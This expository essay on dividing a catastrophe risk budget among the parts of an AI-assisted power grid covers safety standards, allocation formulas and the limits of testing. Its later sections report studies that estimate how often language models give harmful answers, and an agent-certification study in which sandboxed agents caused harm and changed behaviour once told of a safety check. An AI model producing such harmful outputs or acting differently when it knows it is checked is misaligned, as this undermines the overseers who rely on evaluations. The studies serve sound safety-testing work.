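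Like aviation's rules, the standard requires a calculated probability only for random hardware failures and relies on prescribed working methods against systematic ones. Analog Devices' *desirable properties of software*, a chip manufacturer's guide to the standard, describes sets of techniques that developers apply as rigorously as the SIL requires. Higher levels can also require duplicate hardware, whatever the calculated probability. Lundteigen's reason for having levels as well as probabilities is that an engineer cannot tell from a probability which software methods or procedures to use.

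The SIL therefore links a numerical target to a set of working methods, but following the methods does not show that the software meets the target. If the program in the new safety function contains an error that disables it on 1 demand in 100, the function fails on about 1.5 × 10⁻² of demands, while the hardware calculation still gives 5 × 10⁻³. The vessel then bursts three times as often as the owner tolerates.

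### Cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, adapts IEC 61508 and has its own levels, A to D. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how many drivers could avoid that harm, rather than calculating the required risk reduction from an accident frequency. A potentially fatal hazard in an everyday situation gets level D if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, and level B if at least 99% could. As with MCAS, the target depends on an assumption about the person at the controls, made before anyone calculates a failure rate.

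At level D of ISO 26262, random hardware failures that would violate a safety goal, such as "the car must not steer by itself", must average less than 10⁻⁸ per hour over the vehicle's operating life. For a million cars that each run 400 hours a year, this allows up to four such failures a year across the fleet. The limit applies to each safety goal separately, and the standard sets no limit on the total across goals. Like the FAA, the standard treats the figure as a guide for judging designs, not as a prediction of how many accidents will happen.

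Like ARP4754 in aviation, ISO 26262 lets designers split a requirement between two elements if each could meet the safety goal on its own and the two are sufficiently independent. This is called decomposition. A level D requirement can become two level B requirements, or one at level C and one at level A. For example, a steering controller and a separate monitor that can switch it off might both be level B. If the designers cannot show independence, both elements stay at level D.

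If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, each permitted pair adds up to the original level. Decomposition relaxes only the requirements against systematic faults, and the hardware target stays at 10⁻⁸ per hour for the two elements together. Adding levels resembles multiplying probabilities, with each level as a fixed factor, but systematic faults have no probabilities to multiply. Two level B development processes may well be as good as one level D process, but the rule rests on engineering judgement rather than calculation.

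### How the standards treat AI

A neural network's mistakes are also systematic, and the prescribed software methods fit it as poorly here as in aviation. ISO and the IEC addressed this in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, with the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I.** Developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
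- **Class II.** Existing standards cover only part of what is necessary, but developers can identify additional methods to cover the rest.
- **Class III.** Existing standards do not suffice, and nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

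The report combines these classes with the way a system uses the AI. In the most demanding use, the AI is part of the safety system and may make decisions automatically. Less direct uses include AI that helps engineers develop a safety function, and AI outside the safety function that still affects it indirectly. For all of these uses, the report offers no adequate approach for class III and assumes that the AI does not continue learning in operation. It allows class III AI, and learning in operation, only where the AI is separated so that it cannot affect the safety function, for example in a software sandbox. The classes have no assigned failure probabilities, so an analyst can't turn a class into a number for a LOPA row.

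The draft third edition of IEC 61508 keeps the same classes. It covers class I software, and it covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new technical specification on AI and functional safety. For class III, SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs the software. Voting on the new edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026) from the standards tracker Genorma. Experts from the international committees for AI and for functional safety are writing TS 22440 together, according to BSI. The comment period on its third part, a set of application examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

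Guidance on AI is further along in some industries than in others. ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles that includes a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. For railways, iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the software standard that would give guidance on AI in areas that are not safety-critical.

### The power grid as a layer problem

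These standards suggest treating the grid's AI optimiser as a source of danger and assigning the protection to conventional equipment. The optimiser's share of the grid's budget was 3 × 10⁻⁴ over five years, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Suppose it produces a schedule that would black out the region once in ten years, and the control room misses 1 in 10 of these. The backup controller may then fail on at most 6 × 10⁻³ of the remaining cases. This is SIL 2, which established methods can achieve if the controller's software is conventional. The optimiser itself then needs evidence only that it makes a dangerous mistake no more than once in ten years. Using a second neural network as the backup controller would not help in the same way, because it would be AI inside the safety system and probably class II or III.

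This arrangement is most vulnerable to a rise in the rate of dangerous schedules. The 2024 technical report notes that AI outside a safety function can change how often that function has to act. If a software update makes the optimiser run the lines closer to their limits, and dangerous schedules start to occur once a year, the expected number of blackouts rises to 6 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Over five years that is 3 × 10⁻³, three times the budget for the entire grid, even though the control room and the backup controller work as well as before.

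## Which rule should decide the size of each share?

The grid example gave 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the forecasting software, 3 × 10⁻⁴ to the optimiser, 1 × 10⁻⁴ to the communication link and 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the control room, without using a rule to choose these shares. Any other four shares with the same sum would also keep the total within budget. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (MIL-HDBK-338B, 1998) notes that the allocation problem has infinitely many solutions in theory, so engineers need a procedure for choosing one.

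### Past failures, complexity and importance

The simplest procedure is equal shares. With a budget B and n parts, each part gets

pᵢ = B / n.

According to the handbook, an equal split is reasonable when engineers know only that the system has n parts in series. Its main weakness is that a part that is hard to make reliable gets the same share as an easy one.

The ARINC method, which takes its name from a US company, uses past failure rates instead. If part i has failed at rate λᵢ and the whole system may fail at rate λ*, the part's limit is

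λᵢ* = λ* × λᵢ / Σλ.

In the handbook's example, three subsystems fail at 0.003, 0.001 and 0.004 per hour, and the system may fail at only 0.005. Their limits are 0.001875, 0.000625 and 0.0025, so each subsystem has to cut its rate by 37.5%. Equal percentage cuts make sense if past failure rates reflect how hard each part is to improve. But the rule also gives half the budget to the subsystem with the worst record, which may be the one that nobody has tried to fix.

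The AGREE method, from a US military advisory group of the 1950s, weights parts by complexity and importance. Part i has nᵢ of the system's N components and runs for time tᵢ. Its importance wᵢ is the chance that the system fails if the part does. If the system must survive with probability R, the part's limit is

λᵢ = nᵢ × (−ln R) / (N × wᵢ × tᵢ).

For a small budget, this gives a share of about B × nᵢ / (N × wᵢ). Reliability Analytics works through a system of four modules, each with 20 components, that must survive a four-hour mission with probability 0.9. Each module then needs an average of 152 hours between failures. If only 10% of one module's failures would stop the system, that module needs 13 hours. But if that importance figure is wrong and every failure of the module stops the system, the chance of surviving the mission falls to 0.684. PTC's *AGREE Allocation Method Calculations*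 warns that the allocated rates need not add up to the system's rate, so anyone checking the total has to multiply each rate by its importance first.

The grid's optimiser, for example, has an importance of 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is the chance that the control room and the backup controller both fail to stop a bad schedule. Component counts are less useful here because a neural network has no obvious equivalent, and its number of parameters is not a count of things that can break.

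Engineers who have neither records nor component counts can use ratings. In the Department of Defense handbook's feasibility method, they rate each subsystem from 1 to 10 on intricacy, immaturity of the technology, operating time and harshness of the environment, then multiply the four ratings and divide the budget in proportion to the products. In an example with six subsystems, guidance has a product of 2,500 out of a total of 7,720, so it gets 32% of the budget. Rating its environment 10 instead of 5 would have raised its share to 49%, so a team that rates its own work has a reason to describe it as difficult.

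### The cheapest division

None of these formulas includes the cost of meeting a limit. Suppose reducing part i's failure probability to pᵢ costs kᵢ ln(1/pᵢ). Each tenfold reduction then costs about 2.3kᵢ, however low the probability already is.

The cheapest division minimises Σ kᵢ ln(1/pᵢ) while the pᵢ add up to B. Loosening part i's share slightly saves kᵢ/pᵢ per unit of probability. If this saving were larger for one part than for another, moving a little of the budget to the first part would lower the total cost. At the minimum, the saving must therefore equal the same number μ for every part, which gives pᵢ = kᵢ/μ. The shares add up to B, so μ = Σk/B and

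pᵢ = B × kᵢ / Σk.

μ acts as a price of risk. The table applies the rule to three parts with hypothetical costs and a budget of 10⁻³.

| Part | Cost of each tenfold reduction | Cheapest share | Cost at that share | Cost at an equal share (3.3 × 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | $1m | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | $4.0m | $3.5m |
| Forecasting | $3m | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | $10.6m | $10.4m |
| Optimiser | $6m | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | $19.3m | $20.9m |
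| Total | $10m | 10⁻³ | $33.9m | $34.8m |

The cheapest division costs only about $0.9m, or 2.5%, less than equal shares, even though one part is six times as expensive to improve as another. A planner who got the costs backwards and gave the link 6 × 10⁻⁴ and the optimiser 1 × 10⁻⁴ would spend $37.8m, $3m more than with equal shares.

Equal shares are a good choice when nobody knows which parts will be expensive. If three parts have a combined cost of $10m per tenfold reduction in risk, equal shares cost at most $4.8m more than the cheapest division. Any unequal division could exceed the minimum by more, because the most expensive part might have the smallest share.

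The result depends on how cost rises as a share shrinks. If testing is the main expense, cost rises much faster, because showing that a failure probability is below p takes about 3/p runs without a failure. The cheapest shares are then proportional to the square root of the cost per run. At $1, $3 and $6 a run, equal shares cost $90,000 and the cheapest division costs about $80,500, roughly 10% less.

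Past failure rates do not appear in the cost formula. A part's starting failure rate changes the total cost but not the cheapest shares, unless that rate is already below the part's share. The Department of Defense handbook's minimum-effort algorithm covers that case. It assumes that improvement takes the same effort for every subsystem, lowers the worst failure rates to a common level and leaves the rest alone. For the three subsystems in the ARINC example, it would lower the rates of 0.003 and 0.004 to 0.002 and leave 0.001 unchanged. If the cost is logarithmic with the same k for each subsystem, this costs 1.10k, compared with 1.41k for the ARINC limits and 1.46k for equal shares. Equal shares cost the most here because the best subsystem is already below its limit and the unused part of its share is wasted.

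### Moving unused risk to where it helps

The same waste often occurs in robot planning. In chance-constrained planning, software chooses a course of action while keeping the probability of breaking any constraint below a limit. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, give the example of a racing driver who accepts a small total chance of hitting a wall and keeps a safety margin from it. Narrowing the margin at a corner shortens the route, while narrowing it on a straight gains almost nothing, so a good driver takes the risk at the corner.

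Iterative risk allocation starts with equal shares. For example, a plan with ten time steps and a 5% budget gives each step 0.5%. Suppose the best path stays well clear of the walls at six steps, and the actual risk at each is only 0.1%. The algorithm lowers those shares part of the way, perhaps to 0.3%, which frees 1.2%. It splits this among the four steps where the path touches its safety margin, raising each to 0.8%, and then plans again. A round never makes the plan worse, because the old path still satisfies every limit and the looser limits may allow a better one.

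Ono and Williams tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the seafloor with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. The vehicle's average height above the seafloor was 55.2 metres, compared with 99.3 metres under an older method. The older method spreads risk evenly, but it also uses a much looser bound than the union bound, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from adjusting the shares.

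*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) provides a cleaner comparison, using a simulated spacecraft docking with a 3% limit on the risk of leaving its safe corridor. The true risk was 1.23% with equal shares and 2.998% with iterative allocation, which only slightly reduced the quantity being minimised. The optimised plan also let the spacecraft's final state vary more, which is useful if tight control takes a lot of effort. This is a poor trade for a catastrophe budget, because the optimiser used nearly all of the budget, whereas equal shares left more than half of it unused, which protected against errors in the model.

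Moving risk freely also assumes that all failures are equally bad. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, let users set separate limits for different kinds of failure. In their example of a personal aircraft, the plan may have up to a 1% chance of missing its goals but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or no-fly zone. The planner cannot use the first allowance to exceed the second.

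*Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* (Williams and Ono, 2009) extends the method by using a market to divide risk among several agents. It adjusts a price, which plays the role of μ, until demand for risk matches supply, a process economists call tâtonnement. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) points out that methods that alternate between choosing the shares and choosing how the controller reacts to disturbances may never converge, even to a local optimum. It instead prepares a set of possible reactions in advance and chooses one together with the shares.

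### Dividing a total after measuring it

Banks have the opposite problem. They measure the risk of a whole portfolio and then ask how much each business contributed. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, explains the Euler principle, which sets a business's contribution equal to the rate at which total risk ρ rises as that business grows:

contributionᵢ = ∂ρ/∂uᵢ, where uᵢ is the size of business i and every uᵢ is 1 today.

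The Euler contributions add up exactly to ρ if doubling every business doubles the total risk. Suppose two independent businesses have losses with standard deviations of 3 and 4. The combined standard deviation is 5, and the Euler contributions are 9/5 = 1.8 and 16/5 = 3.2. If each business's share were instead the drop in the combined standard deviation when that business is removed, the shares would be 1 and 2, leaving 2 of the 5 unallocated.

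The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, averages the risk that a part adds over every order in which the parts could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that exclude i, and v is the risk of a group. The first business adds 3 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its value is 2. The second adds 4 or 2, so its value is 3.

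Neither method gives a design team a fixed limit, whereas a share set in advance does not change when another team does badly. If the second business doubles its standard deviation to 8, the first one's Euler contribution falls from 1.8 to about 1.05 even though the first business has not changed. Tasche cites the criticism that Euler allocation does not suit the decentralised risk management of large institutions.

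The methods are more useful for reviewing a system after an assessment, though Euler allocation does not work for every kind of failure. Suppose a blackout happens only if a bad schedule and a failed backup occur together, with independent probabilities p₁ and p₂. Doubling both probabilities quadruples the risk, so the Euler contributions add up to twice the total. The Shapley value, calculated against a baseline in which neither part fails, assigns half the risk to each cause.

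### The reserve

All four methods in the Department of Defense handbook divide the whole requirement among the listed subsystems, leaving no reserve. If those subsystems use their full shares, any unlisted cause of failure takes the total over budget, unless it only occurs alongside a listed one. A list of the ways a new AI system can fail is almost certainly incomplete, so its budget needs a reserve to stay within the total when the listed failures use their full shares.

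There does not seem to be a standard formula for sizing the reserve. In practice, the budget is often divided into a round number of shares, and any unused shares act as the reserve. Aviation divided its target among 100 assumed catastrophic conditions, so an aircraft with only 60 would have 40% of its budget left. Offshore operators hold each event to a tenth of the limit, which leaves a reserve when there are fewer than ten events.

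An operator with good accident records could instead count how many past accidents came from causes missing from the earlier analysis. One in five would suggest a reserve of about 20%, which is what the grid has. However, the reserve should not shrink in proportion to the budget. If unlisted causes contribute 2 × 10⁻⁴, they take up 20% of a budget of 10⁻³ but 40% of a budget of 5 × 10⁻⁴. No division among the known causes can meet a budget below 2 × 10⁻⁴, because reducing the known causes does not make the unlisted ones rarer.

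Without a record, the operator has to estimate the chance that the analysis is wrong, as Ord and colleagues recommend. A 5% chance that the list omits something serious, and a 1-in-200 chance of a blackout if it does, would call for a reserve of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, slightly more than the operator has set aside. Both inputs are guesses, but a reserve of zero would rest on a worse guess, that omissions add no risk.

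The operator also has to keep the other rules from allocating the reserve. Iterative risk allocation gives any unassigned probability to whichever limits are binding, so the operator has to subtract the reserve from the budget before running the algorithm.

### Choosing a rule for the grid

The operator has no failure record for the optimiser and no reliable cost curve, so a sensible start is to set aside the 2 × 10⁻⁴ reserve and split the rest equally, giving each of the four parts 2 × 10⁻⁴. ARINC shares would suit a later version of the same system running under similar conditions, and the cost rule becomes worthwhile once the teams can estimate what their improvements would cost.

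The equal shares can then change as evidence arrives. If the optimiser's team can support only 4 × 10⁻⁴, the operator has to find another 2 × 10⁻⁴. The communication link's team might show that 5 × 10⁻⁵ is enough, and the forecasting team that 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ is. Together these reductions would free the 2 × 10⁻⁴ without using the reserve. Each transfer uses up slack that could have covered an error in a team's figures, so the operator should ask for stronger evidence to reduce a part's share than to leave it unchanged.

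## Can anyone show that a part stays within its share?

The most direct evidence that a component stays within its share is a long run of trials without a failure. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. A team that has seen no failures in n trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

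For aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule requires 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In the grid example, the operator first gave the communication link a share of 10⁻⁴ over five years. Testing this directly would take 30,000 five-year deployments with no blackout caused by the link. If the link caused one blackout, the operator would need about 47,000 deployments in total to support the same claim, assuming it had decided in advance when to look at the results.

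A link that only just met its share would have a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 30,000 deployments without a blackout. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true failure probability would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, 28 times lower than its share.

### The case against testing software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that limit, a single unit would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 units running in parallel would take about 114 years to produce the first failure.

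Programmers normally fix bugs as they find them, and reliability growth models use the pattern of past failures to predict how reliable the corrected program is. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six bug fixes. At ten inputs per second, the flight system is allowed to fail on at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. The model predicts that fixing 23 bugs would achieve this, but that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

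Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. After 40 failures in a command and control system they analysed, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 71 times.

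They also show that a failure-free record proves little. An observer who knows nothing else about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect a 50% chance that it runs for another 1,000. To expect the same chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours of testing, unless they already had strong reasons to trust the program. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another part of the standard recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

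### Proof, decomposition and faster tests

A mathematical proof can rule out some failures without any trials. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its environment, which may not match reality. Proofs can also contain mistakes. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

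The review also distinguishes proofs and careful development, which support the claim that software has no dangerous fault, from failure-free testing, which supports an upper limit on how often it fails. Conservative Bayesian methods combine the two kinds of evidence by making the least favourable assumption about whatever the assessor doesn't know.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a component has no dangerous fault. After n trials without a failure, the worst case for the other 10% is that the component fails about once in n trials, which is rare enough that the trials could have missed it. The assessor should then plan for a failure probability of about 0.04/n, so about 400 trials would support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. An assessor who began by treating every failure probability as equally likely would need about 10,000 trials for the same result.

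The result depends heavily on the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that, after n successes in n past projects, gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. Eight past products without a dangerous fault would therefore justify 90% for the ninth. But the company would have to know that all eight had no dangerous faults and that the ninth was similar enough to them, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

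Decomposition means testing the parts separately and combining the results in a model. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that this is tractable only if the model has few interacting components and their failures affect each other in simple ways. Whether it saves any testing depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a system of ten parts has a failure limit of 10⁻³ and fails if any part fails. Testing the whole system takes 3,000 trials, but testing each part against a tenth of that limit takes 30,000 trials per part. If a catastrophe requires two independent layers to fail, a limit of 10⁻⁴ for the pair can be met with a limit of 10⁻² for each layer. Each layer then needs 300 trials, compared with 30,000 for testing the pair together.

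Testers can also run a system faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 days of testing could show that a system meets their flight requirement, if it receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. The grid's optimiser issues 525,600 instructions in a five-year deployment. At a tenth of a second per instruction, simulating 30,000 deployments would take about 50 years on one computer, or six months on a hundred.

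Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually need more time for each input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt was now whether the test equipment could be trusted, including the program that checks each answer. If a grid simulator leaves out ice storms, running it for longer will not reveal that a schedule fails during an ice storm.

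### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

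Real fleets have since grown much larger. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, about a fifth of the 275 million. They found significantly fewer crashes involving injuries or airbag deployments than human benchmarks would predict. Such crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so a comparison needs fewer miles. Using the result as evidence about deaths assumes that software avoids fatal crashes at least as well as minor ones.

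A grid operator could similarly count near misses, such as overloaded lines that the control room relieved in time. This works only if near misses and blackouts have the same causes. An attacker who damages transformers may cause a blackout with no near misses before it.

### Rare behaviour in language models

It is much harder to believe that a language model has no dangerous fault, because it normally chooses its words at random and can still give an unlikely answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

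The researchers use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, sample from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original. The original's rate of harmful answers is then 0.2/2,000, or 10⁻⁴. In 500 samples, the unsafe version would produce about 100 harmful answers, while the original would probably produce none.

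These estimates matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the direct estimates used 10,000 samples per request, so they can't confirm the method's accuracy far below 10⁻⁴. The estimates can also be too low if the original model can cause harm in a way that the unsafe version rarely does. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version. It samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

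An estimate for one request is a poor guide to the risk of a whole deployment. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict the risk from the worst request in a large deployment using a small test.

They first estimate the probability that each test request produces the bad behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten highest results, on a scale where a straight line means that the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If this continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability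 of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the results instead of the highest ten, forecast too low a value 72% of the time.

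The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer can use such a forecast as a warning of a problem, but it is weak evidence that a component is within a share of 10⁻⁴.

In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test data. They assumed the deployment would receive the same kinds of requests as the test, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

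### Certifying a change to an AI agent

Operators often change an AI system after approving it, for example by tightening a safety check or installing a new model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, ask how much of the old evidence still applies. They replay logs of the old system up to the first step where the new rule would lead to a different action. If there is no such step, the log gives the outcome. If the new rule stops the agent, the operator can decide in advance how to count the stop. If the agent continues with an action the log doesn't contain, the researchers restore a saved copy of its environment and run the agent from there.

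They also prove a lower limit on the testing needed. Let q be the true chance of harm per episode, q* the highest acceptable chance, α the chance of approving an unsafe change and β the chance of rejecting the safe one. A live test that does not rely on the log needs, on average, at least

kl(1 − β, α) / kl(q, q*) episodes,

where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how easily a test can tell the two probabilities apart. With α = 5% and β = 10%, a true rate of 15.8% and a ceiling of 25%, the minimum is about 95 episodes. For a true rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a ceiling of 10⁻⁴, it is about 155,000.

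Logs can reduce this number if they settle most episodes. Suppose the new rule leaves 1% of episodes unsettled, those cause harm 1 time in 1,000, and the others add a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁵ based on the log, for the same total of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The minimum is then about 740 reruns instead of 155,000 live episodes. However, this treats the 4 × 10⁻⁵ as known, and the operator would need a very large log to establish it.

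The reruns must also behave like real operation. If the restored environment could change the chance of harm by 0.002, the minimum in this example doubles to about 1,500 reruns. With a possible change of 0.005, no number of reruns is enough, because the error could be as large as the gap between the true risk and the ceiling.

The researchers tested the method on agents running commands in a sandbox, with a harm ceiling of 25%. They evaluated two safety checks that refuse a risky action and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether to approve either check. Rerunning only the episodes that each check would have blocked gave harm rates of 27.9% and 15.8%, so the first check was rejected and the second approved. Live tests gave 28.8% and 16.5% and led to the same decisions. The reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both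 decisions reliably.

A new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so the log was useless for predicting its behaviour. An operator who replaces the grid's optimiser with a new model may have to collect the evidence again. Telling the agent about a safety check also changed its behaviour, so the logs no longer predicted what it would do.

### Which shares a team can test

Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no single numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence its builders can collect. The table shows how much testing is needed when a computer can run a realistic trial in ten seconds.

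| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials without a failure | One computer | 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻² per trial | 300 | 50 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Below 10⁻⁴ per trial | 30,000 | 3.5 days | 5 minutes |
| Below 10⁻⁶ per trial | 3 million | 347 days | 8 hours |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per trial | 3 billion | 951 years | 347 days |

Computing power is therefore rarely an obstacle to estimating risks down to 10⁻⁶ per trial, if the simulation is accurate enough to support such a small number. Real operation provides much less evidence. If 1,000 grids ran for a year without a blackout, the operator could claim a risk below 3 × 10⁻³ per grid per year, which is 15 times the yearly budget. A catastrophe share of 10⁻⁴ over five years has to rest on an argument, which may be wrong.

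The layered design from the process industry makes that argument smaller. It allowed the optimiser one dangerous schedule in ten years, the control room 1 miss in 10 and the backup controller 6 failures in 1,000. Thirty years of operation without a dangerous schedule, spread over several grids, would support the first figure, 30 realistic drills without a miss the second, and 500 staged emergencies without a failure the third. At 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one of the three claims is wrong could be as high as 15%, so the operator would probably want longer tests. Separate tests also cannot show that the control room and the backup controller fail independently, which the calculation assumes when it multiplies their failure probabilities.

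## What happens to the budget when parts fail together?

The union bound holds even when parts fail together, so adding their shares of the budget remains valid, but multiplying the failure probabilities of layers has no such guarantee. The grid example multiplied the control room's 1 miss in 10 by the backup controller's 6 failures in 1,000, which is correct only if the control room is no more likely to miss a bad schedule when the backup controller is also failing. A bad data feed that serves both could make a miss much more likely.

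### What a shared cause does to redundancy

The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group, while the rest are the part's own. If each of two redundant channels fails with probability Q, both fail with probability

[(1 − β)Q]² + βQ.

With Q = 10⁻³ and β = 5%, the first term is 9 × 10⁻⁷ and the second is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes.

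| Channels, each failing with probability 10⁻³ | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adding a third channel makes total failure a thousand times rarer if the channels fail independently, but it reduces the risk by less than 2% if they share causes of failure. Halving β to 2.5% would reduce the risk much more, to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ with two channels.

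Doubt about independence has the same effect as a known shared cause. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the two channels are independent, and that if they are wrong, the channels always fail together. The probability that both fail is then 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻³, which is again 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. Even at 99.9% confidence, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the result of multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities.

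The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, uses the more detailed alpha-factor model in its own risk models of nuclear plants. Analysts take records of failures in groups of similar parts, and αₖ is the fraction of those events in which exactly k parts failed. For three parts, any one of which is enough, the probability that all fail is

(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q.

Suppose the records contain 95 single failures, 3 double and 2 triple. With Q = 10⁻³, the formula gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. The beta-factor model gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ because it counts the double failures as if they had disabled all three parts. The NRC still sees a use for the beta-factor model where data are scarce, as they are for anyone deploying a new AI system, but the operator would then have to guess β.

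If there is no evidence about dependence between two layers, the safe assumption is that the pair is as likely to fail as the better layer alone. The weaker layer could miss every demand that the better one misses, and so add no protection.

The grid's optimiser produced a dangerous schedule once in ten years. If the control room missed every schedule that defeated the backup controller, there would be 6 × 10⁻⁴ blackouts a year, or 3 × 10⁻³ over five years, which is three times the budget for the whole grid. If it missed only half of those schedules, the five-year figure would be 1.5 × 10⁻³, still over the budget.

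### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

The NRC can estimate its factors because there are failure records for pumps and generators. Software designers hoped to avoid shared faults through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test inputs before the researchers ran it on a million more. The versions were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often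 than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson concluded that any reliability analysis of multi-version systems must include dependent errors.

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985 that requires no contact between the teams. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's version fails on input x. Two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

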